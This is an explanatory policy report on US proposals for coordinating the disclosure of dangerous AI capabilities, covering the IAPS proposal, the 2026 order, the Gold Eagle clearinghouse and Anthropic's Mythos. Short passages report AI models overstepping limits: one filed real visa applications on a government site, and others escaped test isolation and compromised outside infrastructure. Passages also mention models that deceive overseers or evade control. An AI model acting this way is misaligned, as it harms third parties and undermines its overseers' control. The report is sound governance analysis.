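# A Federal Office for Sharing Safety-Critical Information About Dual-Use AI

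## What the office would do, and why it was proposed

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities before release. A test might show, for example, that an unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids. The developer can lock down the model, but it doesn't operate the grid. Someone outside the company has to receive the finding, judge how urgent it is and get it to the people who can protect the grid, preferably before anyone hostile learns of it. Since 2024, researchers and policymakers in the United States have proposed several plans for a federal office, or a substitute for one, to do this.

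The office was proposed because companies had begun testing AI models for dangerous abilities before anyone had settled what should follow a worrying result. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a memo addressed to Congress, warned that an independent researcher might post the details of a dangerous hacking ability online, where attackers could read them as early as defenders. Or a company might keep quiet, afraid that a report would leak its trade secrets or expose it to regulators. Even if a report reached the government, it could stall there, because no agency was clearly responsible for responding to particular AI-powered threats. These were predictions, and the memo said that tests of the best models of mid-2024 gave no cause for immediate concern. It called for a small "fire alarm" that Congress could enlarge later.

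A real case became public on 2 December 2026, when the US government said that discoveries by AI companies affected how secure some present-day cryptography is. Anthropic and OpenAI followed within days, each confirming that it had found flaws of its own in the cryptography behind internet security and was working with officials (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption*).

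### What counts as a dual-use capability

The thing to report is a dual-use capability, meaning an ability of an AI model that could seriously harm security or public safety and may also serve defence. Kraprayoon and colleagues took their wording from the 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 3(k) of that order defined a type of large, general-purpose model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. It gave three examples:

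- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks, by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

The list follows the words "such as", so a capability could qualify without appearing on it. A model also counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous ability. This makes sense if the concern is theft, since a thief may be able to remove the safeguards. The definition included no measure of "serious risk", so it would have been little help to a company with a borderline test result.

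The order now in force, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower. Under it, the government gives special attention to any "covered frontier model", a label that depends only on a model's cyber capabilities and not on whether it could help someone build a pathogen.

"Dual-use" has an older meaning in export control, where it refers to goods with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI with such goods, including sensors, lasers and avionics. For AI models, the more useful contrast is between attack and defence. An ability to find flaws in grid software is equally useful to an intruder and an engineer. Other capabilities are less balanced. For example, it is hard to see how a defender would use a model's ability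 to deceive its overseers, other than by studying it.

### Finders, coordinator and defenders

Kraprayoon and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The finder is whoever first identifies the capability, whether company staff, a government tester, a contractor or an outside researcher. The coordinator is the office, which receives reports, triages them (sorts them by urgency and by who should act), and passes them on. Defenders are the agencies, companies and other bodies that can reduce the harm. A frontier developer can be both finder and defender, because it can restrict access to its own model on the day it discovers the problem.

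In the power-grid example, the company's testers would send the coordinator a report. The coordinator would judge it urgent and forward it to whichever agency leads on cyber threats, most plausibly the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA would check the result and then, with the company's help, use the model to find flaws in grid software before attackers do and report them to the people who maintain it. Other frontier developers might meanwhile test whether their own models can do the same. A report about biological weapons would go instead to health agencies and perhaps to the firms that make DNA to order, which could tighten their screening of customers' requests.

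The coordinator's value would depend on the defenders who receive its information, because it would not fix problems itself. Kraprayoon and colleagues therefore wanted Congress to name a lead agency for each kind of threat. Each agency would run a standing working group of other agencies, companies and experts.

### The precedent in cybersecurity

The scheme borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a software flaw before telling the public. A researcher who finds a flaw contacts the software's maker privately, or goes through a coordinator if the maker is hard to reach or several makers' products share the flaw. The maker writes a patch and users install it. The details then become public, usually after an agreed delay, so others can learn from them.

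The sequence of telling defenders first and the public later carries over well enough, but the trouble comes afterward. A software flaw is in a particular product, its maker can correct it, and once users have installed the patch, the danger from that flaw is largely over. An AI model's capability comes from training. Its developer can limit who uses the model or train it to refuse certain requests, but this doesn't affect the models of rival companies, which use similar methods and may reach the same ability within months. In the case of the cryptography announcements, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are competitors, independently developed the ability to find weaknesses, whether or not they found the same ones.

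A lasting fix usually has to be made outside the AI company, in the systems an attacker would target, which may belong to thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities. There is also no obvious point at which to end secrecy. A software flaw can be disclosed once it is patched, but with an AI capability the coordinator would have to decide when defenders had done enough, or when rivals were so close to matching it that secrecy no longer protected anyone.

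A flaw is also fairly definite, and another researcher can reproduce it, whereas a capability comes in degrees. A capability can go undetected during development, as Kraprayoon and colleagues note, and it can grow after release as people find better ways to use the model. A report that the coordinator rightly set aside might therefore deserve another look months later.

### Why lead time matters

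Such an office can give defenders lead time, the interval between when they learn of a capability and when an attacker can use it. Suppose a rival with weaker security will reach the same capability in six months, and grid operators need four months to repair their software. A report that reaches the operators in one month leaves them a month to spare, but one that takes three months arrives too late for them to finish the repairs in time, even though nobody has attacked yet.

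That interval lasts only while attackers either do not know that the capability exists or cannot get access to a model that has it. They may learn of the capability through leaks, espionage or a boastful post on social media. They may get access if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if a developer publishes them, if a company is careless about which employees can use the model, or if another developer trains an equivalent. General release makes both more likely, because paying customers can then use the model and any of them may discover the capability by accident. A report made before release is therefore much more useful than the same report made afterwards.

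Reporting also puts at risk the secrecy it depends on, because each agency or utility that receives a report could leak it. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could themselves become targets. A coordinator would therefore need to limit who receives each report while still informing the defenders who need to act on it.

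No one knows how long the interval lasts in practice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give cyber defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI sells AI tools, so it has an interest in defenders adopting them quickly, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who offers it. Under the 2026 order, which reflects a similar idea, a developer may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Thirty days may be enough to test a model, though the Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that it is not. Securing the systems the model could attack will often take longer.

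Early notice also does little for a defender who can't act on it. OpenAI itself lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades. A warning about future attacks won't much help a rural hospital that hasn't installed last year's patches, unless somebody also sends money or engineers.

### Capability reports and other kinds of warning

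Governments and companies already exchange several kinds of security information, which proposals for an AI office often treat as one. The power-grid example shows how these kinds differ.

| Kind of information | What it conveys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability report | A model can do something dangerous, though no harm has occurred | In tests, the model breaks into a simulated grid |
| Incident report | A harmful or nearly harmful event has happened | The model gets out of its test environment and into a real utility's network |
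| Vulnerability report | A particular system has a flaw | A grid-control program accepts commands without checking who sent them |
| Intelligence about attackers | Who is attacking, and by what methods | A criminal group is using AI to probe utilities |

Kraprayoon and colleagues favoured capability reports because, unlike incident reports, they can arrive before anything has gone wrong. However, they rely on test results, which predict what someone could do with a model and may overstate or understate it. An incident is firmer evidence and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

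In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself. An office that collected only capability reports would probably never have heard about it, because filling in a form is not a dangerous capability.

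Some events belong in several rows of the table. During internal cybersecurity tests for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced safeguards, models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This was both an incident and evidence of a capability. Any weaknesses the models used were also vulnerabilities, which their owners needed to know about regardless of their interest in AI.

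The clearinghouse in the 2026 order is a central body that collects information about software vulnerabilities and their patches and distributes it to those who need it. The government receives information about AI models' capabilities separately, when developers choose to submit their models for assessment.

### From the 2023 order to the 2026 task force

Federal policy has changed direction more than once. President Biden signed the 2023 order on 30 October 2023, which required some developers to report the results of their safety tests. In June 2024, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed that Congress create a coordinating office and write a reporting requirement into law. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. On 2 June 2026, he signed the 2026 order, which called for a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and a voluntary framework for early access to models. The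 government launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. In October 2026, Trump set up a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The adoption started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI.

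The task force took up reporting almost at once. After the visa episode, its leaders told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to build a reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of talking a model past its safeguards) and other issues, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The last category could include capability reports, but companies are not explicitly asked for them. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so its demand for immediate disclosure rests on political pressure.

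That pressure led six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to agree in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five dated commitments, none of which is to report a dangerous capability to the government.

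It is also undecided whether one office will be in charge. The Commerce Department already manages voluntary reviews of new models, and Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, told Curi (2026), for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that different agencies might each regulate a part of AI. That could suit their expertise, but someone with safety-critical information would still have to work out whom to call.

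### The five designs

Five designs compete to solve that problem:

- an office that Congress would create, with reports that companies must make;
- the voluntary clearinghouse that the government launched in 2026;
- a centre that the intelligence agencies would lead;
- an exchange that industry or an independent body would run;
- a regulator that could also block models.

They differ over how far the law should compel companies to report, and over which agency, if any, has the authority to compel them. They also differ over what a finder should report and how a coordinator should rank it. A company may tell less to an agency that can punish it, and may tell nothing to one it doesn't trust with its secrets. Someone also has to lead the response to each threat once a report comes in. Another question is whether similar exchanges have worked where governments and industries have tried them.

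## The proposal for an office created by Congress, with required reports

The plan for an office created by Congress appeared in two versions in June 2024. The shorter is a memo to Congress that Jam Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The longer is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee, Kraprayoon and others at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

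The memo recommends that Congress fund a coordinating office, require developers of advanced models to report to it, and name the agencies that will lead the response to each kind of threat. The paper makes five further recommendations. It recommends that the government pay for its own testing of AI models and have a standards body write a common format for reports. It also recommends that developers accept reports from outside researchers, prepare plans for responding to dangerous capabilities, and help defenders find protective uses for their models. The two versions differ slightly on where to put the office. The memo recommends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, while the paper lists several candidates without choosing one.

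IAPS began with desk research, then took its draft to 66 experts from government, AI companies, universities, think tanks and firms that test models. Seven attended a trial workshop, and IAPS interviewed the rest individually. It kept revising the design in response to their criticism, so the final recommendations differ a good deal from the first ones. But nobody ran a drill with mock reports or compared the design with a rival. IAPS also tends to report agreement in words like "many" and "several", which makes it hard to tell how many of the 66 dissented. And people who agree to be interviewed about dangerous AI capabilities probably take the subject more seriously than the average expert does.

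Many interviewees said without prompting that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which was one of the clearest points of agreement. The criticism also applies to the plan, which borrows its definition from the 2023 order.

### Four gaps

IAPS found gaps in evaluation, reporting, coordination and defence.

The evaluation gap was that tests of AI models were unreliable and experts had not agreed on which results should count as dangerous. Some tests built for one company's model would not transfer easily to another's. The proposal offered no solution to this problem and relied on the assumption that testing would improve. That is a large assumption, because the proposed system depends on test results.

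People who found something worrying in an AI model had reasons not to report it. Some of these were commercial, but the proposal also describes unusual legal risks. A tester whose model works out nuclear secrets might break the law just by receiving them. Someone who makes an illegal drug to check whether a model can design one might also commit a crime. Many employees and contractors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and no law protected them as whistleblowers. Independent researchers who wanted to tell the government had no obvious place to send a report.

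BIS received the reports that the 2023 order required from companies, but it had neither the mandate nor the staff to distribute them. Companies shared little information with each other because they feared losing trade secrets and weren't sure whether antitrust law allowed such sharing.

The defence gap is that some threats are not clearly any agency's responsibility. Agencies already deal with cyberattacks and disease outbreaks, but it is much less clear who should respond to a model that deceives its operators, or one that can copy itself onto other computers.

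### How a report would travel

Under the proposal, a report would go through five steps:

1. **A finder reports.** Developers of the most advanced models would have to report their test results by a deadline. As a precedent, IAPS cites a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which sets a limit of 72 hours. Other finders could report voluntarily through an online form, and a company's own employees would have a protected channel.
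2. **The coordinator checks and sorts.** Its staff would confirm what kind of danger the results point to and send the report to the working group for that danger. Every agency in the group would receive it at once, so none would have to work out who else knew. If no group covered the danger, the coordinator would lead the response itself until it found a better owner.
3. **The lead agency verifies.** It would try to confirm the result so that the government need not take a company's word for it. This is why the authors wanted Congress to fund testing at the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department centre later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
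4. **Defenders act.** The developer might restrict the model or pause its release. Agencies might test similar models, warn allied governments or ask exposed industries to tighten their defences. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, might refuse to run the model.
5. **Grave cases go higher.** If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House, would take charge.

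A death toll is an awkward trigger for reporting something that hasn't happened. A test may show that a model can break into a simulated hospital network, but the number of people who might die depends on who gets the model and what they attack. In the proposal's example of a cyber threat, CISA goes to the National Security Council because it finds the report alarming. Officials would probably do the same in practice, whatever the written threshold.

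### One place to report, many to respond

Under the proposal, reports go to one office because finders often won't know who needs their information. A company that reports to one office also needs to build only one relationship and learn one set of requirements. The government already has offices like this, such as the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in the Treasury, which collects reports of suspicious transactions.

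The proposal divides the response because responding takes specialised knowledge. An official who understands how a virus spreads is unlikely to know how to secure a pipeline. The government protects critical infrastructure on the same principle, with a different agency responsible for each industry, such as the Department of Energy for the energy sector.

Centralising reports makes a leak more damaging, and a slow office would delay everyone who depends on it for information. IAPS wanted the coordinator to collect only the information it needs to sort reports. IAPS also meant the office as a minimum, leaving other channels open. A company could still call someone it knows at the health department, and developers could still talk to one another directly.

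Those other channels are harmless as long as the law requires reports, because a company that called the health department would still have to report to the coordinator. If reporting were voluntary, companies could use the other channels instead, leaving the coordinator with only some of the information. It might not notice, for example, that three developers had reached the same dangerous ability within a few weeks.

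### The cyber scenario and Anthropic's Mythos

IAPS illustrates the design with an invented case. A leading company finds that a model it is training has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. As in the power-grid example, the company's report reaches CISA, and the government works with the company to find and patch flaws. CISA also alerts the National Security Council, the company tightens its security, and policymakers impose security requirements on AI developers. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and uses it to attack American infrastructure, but the attack has little effect.

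The beginning of this story more or less came true in 2026. On 24 February, Anthropic started using an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally. According to Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's testing, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

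On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not put the model on general sale. Instead it gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Neither the law nor its own safety policy required Anthropic to hold the model back.

Anthropic, as the finder, did roughly what the IAPS design called for when it restricted the model and briefed CISA and the Commerce Department. But it also did much of the coordinator's job by deciding which organisations to equip first. Power, water and health care were barely represented in the initial group. Their representation grew on 2 June, when the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A federal coordinator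 might have given utilities and hospitals higher priority, but it might also have taken longer than Anthropic did to admit anyone. The IAPS design would also do little for defenders abroad, because it covers only American companies, law and agencies.

The bigger departure from the scenario was at CISA, which was supposed to lead the response. On 21 April it still had no access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although the National Security Agency was using it and the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was leading instead. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over its decision to label the company a supply chain risk, and officials were wary of the subject, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy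 Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

CISA had full access to Mythos by June, though Defense One (2026) reported that the cyber director's office had still not set clear parameters for using it. Paubox's *CISA turns to Anthropic's Mythos AI to hunt flaws in federal code* cites a Reuters report that the agency later used the model to scan federal code for flaws.

A reporting law would not have solved CISA's problem. The agency knew about Mythos in April because Anthropic had told it, but it lacked access to the model, enough staff, and instructions. In the paper's scenario, CISA has all of these by the time the report arrives, because Congress has already followed the paper's other recommendations. Mythos is therefore better evidence for naming and equipping a lead agency than for compelling companies to report. It also suggests that the defence gap was wider than the paper assumed, since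 the paper treated cyber as one of the areas where ownership was fairly clear.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, cites a Reuters report of 22 April that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos through an outside vendor.

The scenario ends well only if flaws are patched, and this is where reality falls furthest short of the plan. By 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often look after, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. It was still early, since software makers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't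 keep up.

Six months later they had not caught up. As of 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all severities from Anthropic, and the company had marked 217 of them as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws. Its count probably understates the repairs, because it appears to leave out flaws that Anthropic's partners fixed in their own products, such as the 271 that Mozilla repaired in one version of Firefox, and because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Some of the findings were also duplicates or mistakes. Even with generous allowances for these problems, most of the known flaws seem to remain unfixed.

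Defenders may not get the scenario's full year, either. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

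### What has changed since 2024

Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote that the models of 2024 gave no cause for immediate concern. At the time, AI had barely begun to find unknown software flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first such discovery to 2024. For most of 2025, reports of AI-discovered flaws numbered in the single or double digits. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in February 2026, and Mythos then found thousands.

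AISI measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. These results are limited because the simulated networks had no active defences and the model started each attack already inside. Still, the memo said that Congress should enlarge the office once there was more concrete evidence of major consequences for national security, and that evidence now exists for cyberattacks.

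The Mythos case also raises a doubt about the "fire alarm", the small office, costing about $8 million a year, that the proposal would start with. It was expected to work best for sudden jumps in ability, but several interviewees worried that danger might build up in small steps, none of which would set off the alarm. Mythos was a sudden jump, but AISI also found that a later version of Mythos Preview could finish a simulated attack that no model had finished before. An office that expected one report per model would have missed this. The closer, continuous monitoring that the proposal left for later may already be needed, at least for cyber.

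An article in War on the Rocks argues that information sharing on cyber threats is fairly well developed, but that government and industry have no ready-made way to share information about biological risks from AI. A new office might therefore add more in biology than in cyber, where a company with a worrying result already knows roughly whom to contact.

### Should reports be compulsory?

The best argument for requiring reports is that under a voluntary system, officials hear mainly from companies that want to talk. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos was responsible, but it also showed potential customers that the company had an extraordinarily capable model. A company whose test results would delay a launch or frighten investors has much less reason to disclose them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could even train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before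 officials knew it existed. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) similarly argues that what defenders know should not depend on one firm's decision to disclose.

A legal duty to report would also make a developer's silence more informative. If a developer didn't report, either its tests found nothing or it broke the law. When reporting is optional, the coordinator can't tell whether a silent developer has a safe model or is withholding what it found.

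Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee compliance, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is required, as with bad reactions to vaccines. That evidence may not apply well here, because a coordinator could watch perhaps ten AI companies far more closely than anyone can watch thousands of doctors. IAPS wanted penalties for missing or inaccurate reports, and a way to check what companies report. A more serious problem is that requiring companies to report test results gives them a reason to test less. The law would have to specify which tests to run, which the evaluation gap makes difficult.

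The usual objection is that required reports would burden companies and slow innovation. Kraprayoon and colleagues reply that only a few large developers would have to report, those whose models take enormous computing power to train, and that these companies can afford it. They say standard forms and clear legal protections would keep the paperwork down. They add that their plan doesn't restrict what companies do, and that it spares companies from dealing with new dangers alone.

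The reply is convincing about paperwork, since a company spending billions of dollars on a model can pay someone to fill in a form. It is less convincing about restrictions, because reports would have consequences. The government actions that IAPS lists include compelling a developer to improve its security, and the cyber scenario ends with new rules for the whole industry. The government has already used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A shorter form would not address companies' likely fear that a report will lead to government action they can't control.

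### What Congress has enacted

Congress has not enacted any part of the proposal. No law creates a coordinating office, requires developers to report dangerous capabilities to it, or lists lead agencies for AI threats. As of July 2026, neither BIS nor the Commerce Department's testing centre had a mandate to collect compulsory incident reports, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026).

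The reporting requirement in the 2023 order was the closest thing to an existing part of the proposed system. Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned that the next administration might overturn it, and President Trump did so seven months later. Their fallback was for companies to report voluntarily, under written agreements limiting what agencies could do with the information. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a plan much like theirs, with the same finders and specialised response groups, but treats voluntary reporting as a first stage. The system would begin as a pilot under agencies' existing powers, and Congress would make it compulsory later. The clearinghouse that the government set up in 2026 is also voluntary, but it handles software flaws.

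## The voluntary clearinghouse the government set up in 2026

The 2026 order set up two arrangements. Section 2(d) covers software flaws and led to the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. Section 3 covers AI models that can find and exploit those flaws, and offers developers a way to show such models to the government before release. Section 3 is closer to the office that Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted, but the public knows much less about how it works.

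### What the order says

In the White House's text, section 2(d) gives the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury must consult the national cyber director, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The clearinghouse has three jobs:

- to coordinate scanning, so that participants don't all search the same software for flaws;
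- to find flaws and confirm that they are real;
- to decide which flaws to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and the order doesn't require anyone to report a flaw to the clearinghouse.

Section 3 separately gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to devise classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. A developer can then ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

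The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't say how long the partners should have it to themselves. This second period matters more to a power company, because it is the time the company has to find flaws in its own systems before any paying customer can use the model to look for them.

Section 3(c) states that section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. A developer can therefore release a covered frontier model without showing it to anyone. But the disclaimer does not limit the government's powers outside section 3, including the export controls it used against Anthropic that same month. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent, reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model. A company deciding whether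 to cooperate under the voluntary framework would presumably consider both episodes.

### Who takes part in Gold Eagle

The government launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

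The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) identifies three groups expected to take part under the order: AI companies, or others using their models, to look for flaws; software companies to write patches; and operators of critical infrastructure to install them.

Officials wouldn't say which companies had joined. The White House (2026) credited only "open-source software partners" and American infrastructure companies. Anthropic said it would take part, Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, included developers of open-source AI models among the participants. These developers are a different group from the people who maintain open-source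 software. It would be useful to confirm whether they belong, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can't take them back after someone discovers a dangerous capability.

### How a flaw moves through it

Suppose an AI model finds that a grid-control program accepts commands without checking who sent them. The finder reports this to Gold Eagle, whose software merges duplicate reports and checks whether the flaw is real. Engineers from government and industry then decide how urgent it is. If the flaw needs a coordinated response, the report goes to VINCE, a web platform where finders, software makers and coordinators can work on it together. The program's maker writes a patch, and the clearinghouse helps tell the utilities that use the program about it.

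The disclosure process that follows Gold Eagle is well established. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988 and has run VINCE since 2020, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains. CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure programme. CERT/CC and CISA also share a method of sorting flaws by urgency, so the clearinghouse did not need a new one.

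Published accounts differ on whether reports enter through Gold Eagle or VINCE. K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes some of them to VINCE. Steptoe, another law firm, says reports enter through VINCE and then go to Gold Eagle for sorting. CISA's August guidance fits K&L Gates's account better. As *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) quotes it, Gold Eagle takes in AI-enabled reports in bulk, while people making traditional reports should keep using VINCE. But a spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in reports on that scale and use AI to rank them.

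The system was also due to change soon after the launch. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that CISA would open a new platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and require it for all reports to the agency after 17 November. People could still reach CERT/CC through the old portal, but anyone who wanted CISA to act would have to use the new one. A main attraction of a central office is that finders know where to send a report, and Gold Eagle made a poor start on that.

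Mayer Brown noted that the government also hadn't explained at launch how it would choose which software to test, how long participants would keep a flaw to themselves, or whether a software maker could warn its own customers in the meantime. It hadn't said what software makers would promise in return for early notice, either. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

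### Money, staff and early results

The White House said Gold Eagle would use the government's existing authorities and resources, and its announcement gave no budget or staff numbers. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. The order tells the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to developers of AI tools for finding flaws, but those grants wouldn't pay for analysts to handle the results.

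The clearinghouse may need analysts most. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that CERT/CC didn't have the funding for enough of them. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. CISA, already short of staff, is poorly placed to fill the gap, and the White House's latest budget proposal would cut its funding by a further $700 million, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

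At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but it didn't say how many. Cybersecurity Dive reported a month later that the clearinghouse's value was still unclear. Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline straight away, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped. VulnCheck's November count showed no sign that repairs had sped up, but it is weak evidence about Gold Eagle, which may have handled few of the flaws Anthropic reported.

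### Flaws that models find, and findings about models

Gold Eagle would do only part of the coordinator's job in the power-grid example. If a developer's testers discovered that a model could break into grid software, they could send Gold Eagle the particular flaws the model had used, and utilities would then get patches for them. But the utilities would not necessarily learn that a model could now find many more flaws, or that rival developers might soon have similar models.

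That second kind of information falls under section 3, which doesn't provide for a general warning to defenders. It lets the agencies share their assessments of models with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". A utility would have to become a trusted partner to get the model, and the order doesn't require the agencies to tell other utilities that the model exists. Any warning to them would depend on an official's initiative, whereas passing on such warnings would be the main duty of a capability clearinghouse.

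A company with something to tell the government could end up dealing with any of four bodies:

| What the company knows | Where it can go | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Its model found a flaw in grid software | Gold Eagle | Voluntary |
| Its model may be exceptionally good at hacking | The NSA and other agencies, under section 3 | Voluntary, on unpublished terms |
| Its model may pose another danger to national security | The Commerce Department's testing centre | Voluntary agreements with developers |
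| Its model has caused an incident | The reporting system that Emil Michael is building for the White House task force | Officials have told companies to report immediately, but no statute backs them |

The Commerce Department's centre overlaps with section 3. NIST (2026), the centre's parent standards institute, says developers often give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. Specialists from across the government can join the tests and give their views through a joint task force. The 2026 order leaves out biological weapons, and the centre is the nearest thing the government has to a place for findings about them. Like section 3, though, the centre's arrangements provide for testing but include little about who should warn a hospital or a laboratory afterwards.

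Gold Eagle could still give some indirect warning. If one company suddenly began submitting hundreds of serious flaws, officials would have good reason to suspect that it had a much more capable model. But they would get that warning only after the model had found the flaws and someone had chosen to report them, and they would learn nothing from it about dangers outside cybersecurity.

### The unpublished framework

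A White House official told The Next Web that the government had finished the section 3 framework by the deadline. Officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but only a handful attended. The government didn't plan to publish the framework or the list of trusted partners.

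Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the tests but not the framework. There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests, since publishing them could show attackers which abilities worry the NSA most, and developers might train models to score just below the threshold. The case for keeping the framework secret seems weaker, because an attacker would probably gain little from knowing, for example, how a water company applies to become a trusted partner.

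Smaller developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is likely to qualify because of the secrecy. They can ask the government, since the framework exists partly for that purpose, but the Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models and what happened when their own testers tried to make the models misbehave.

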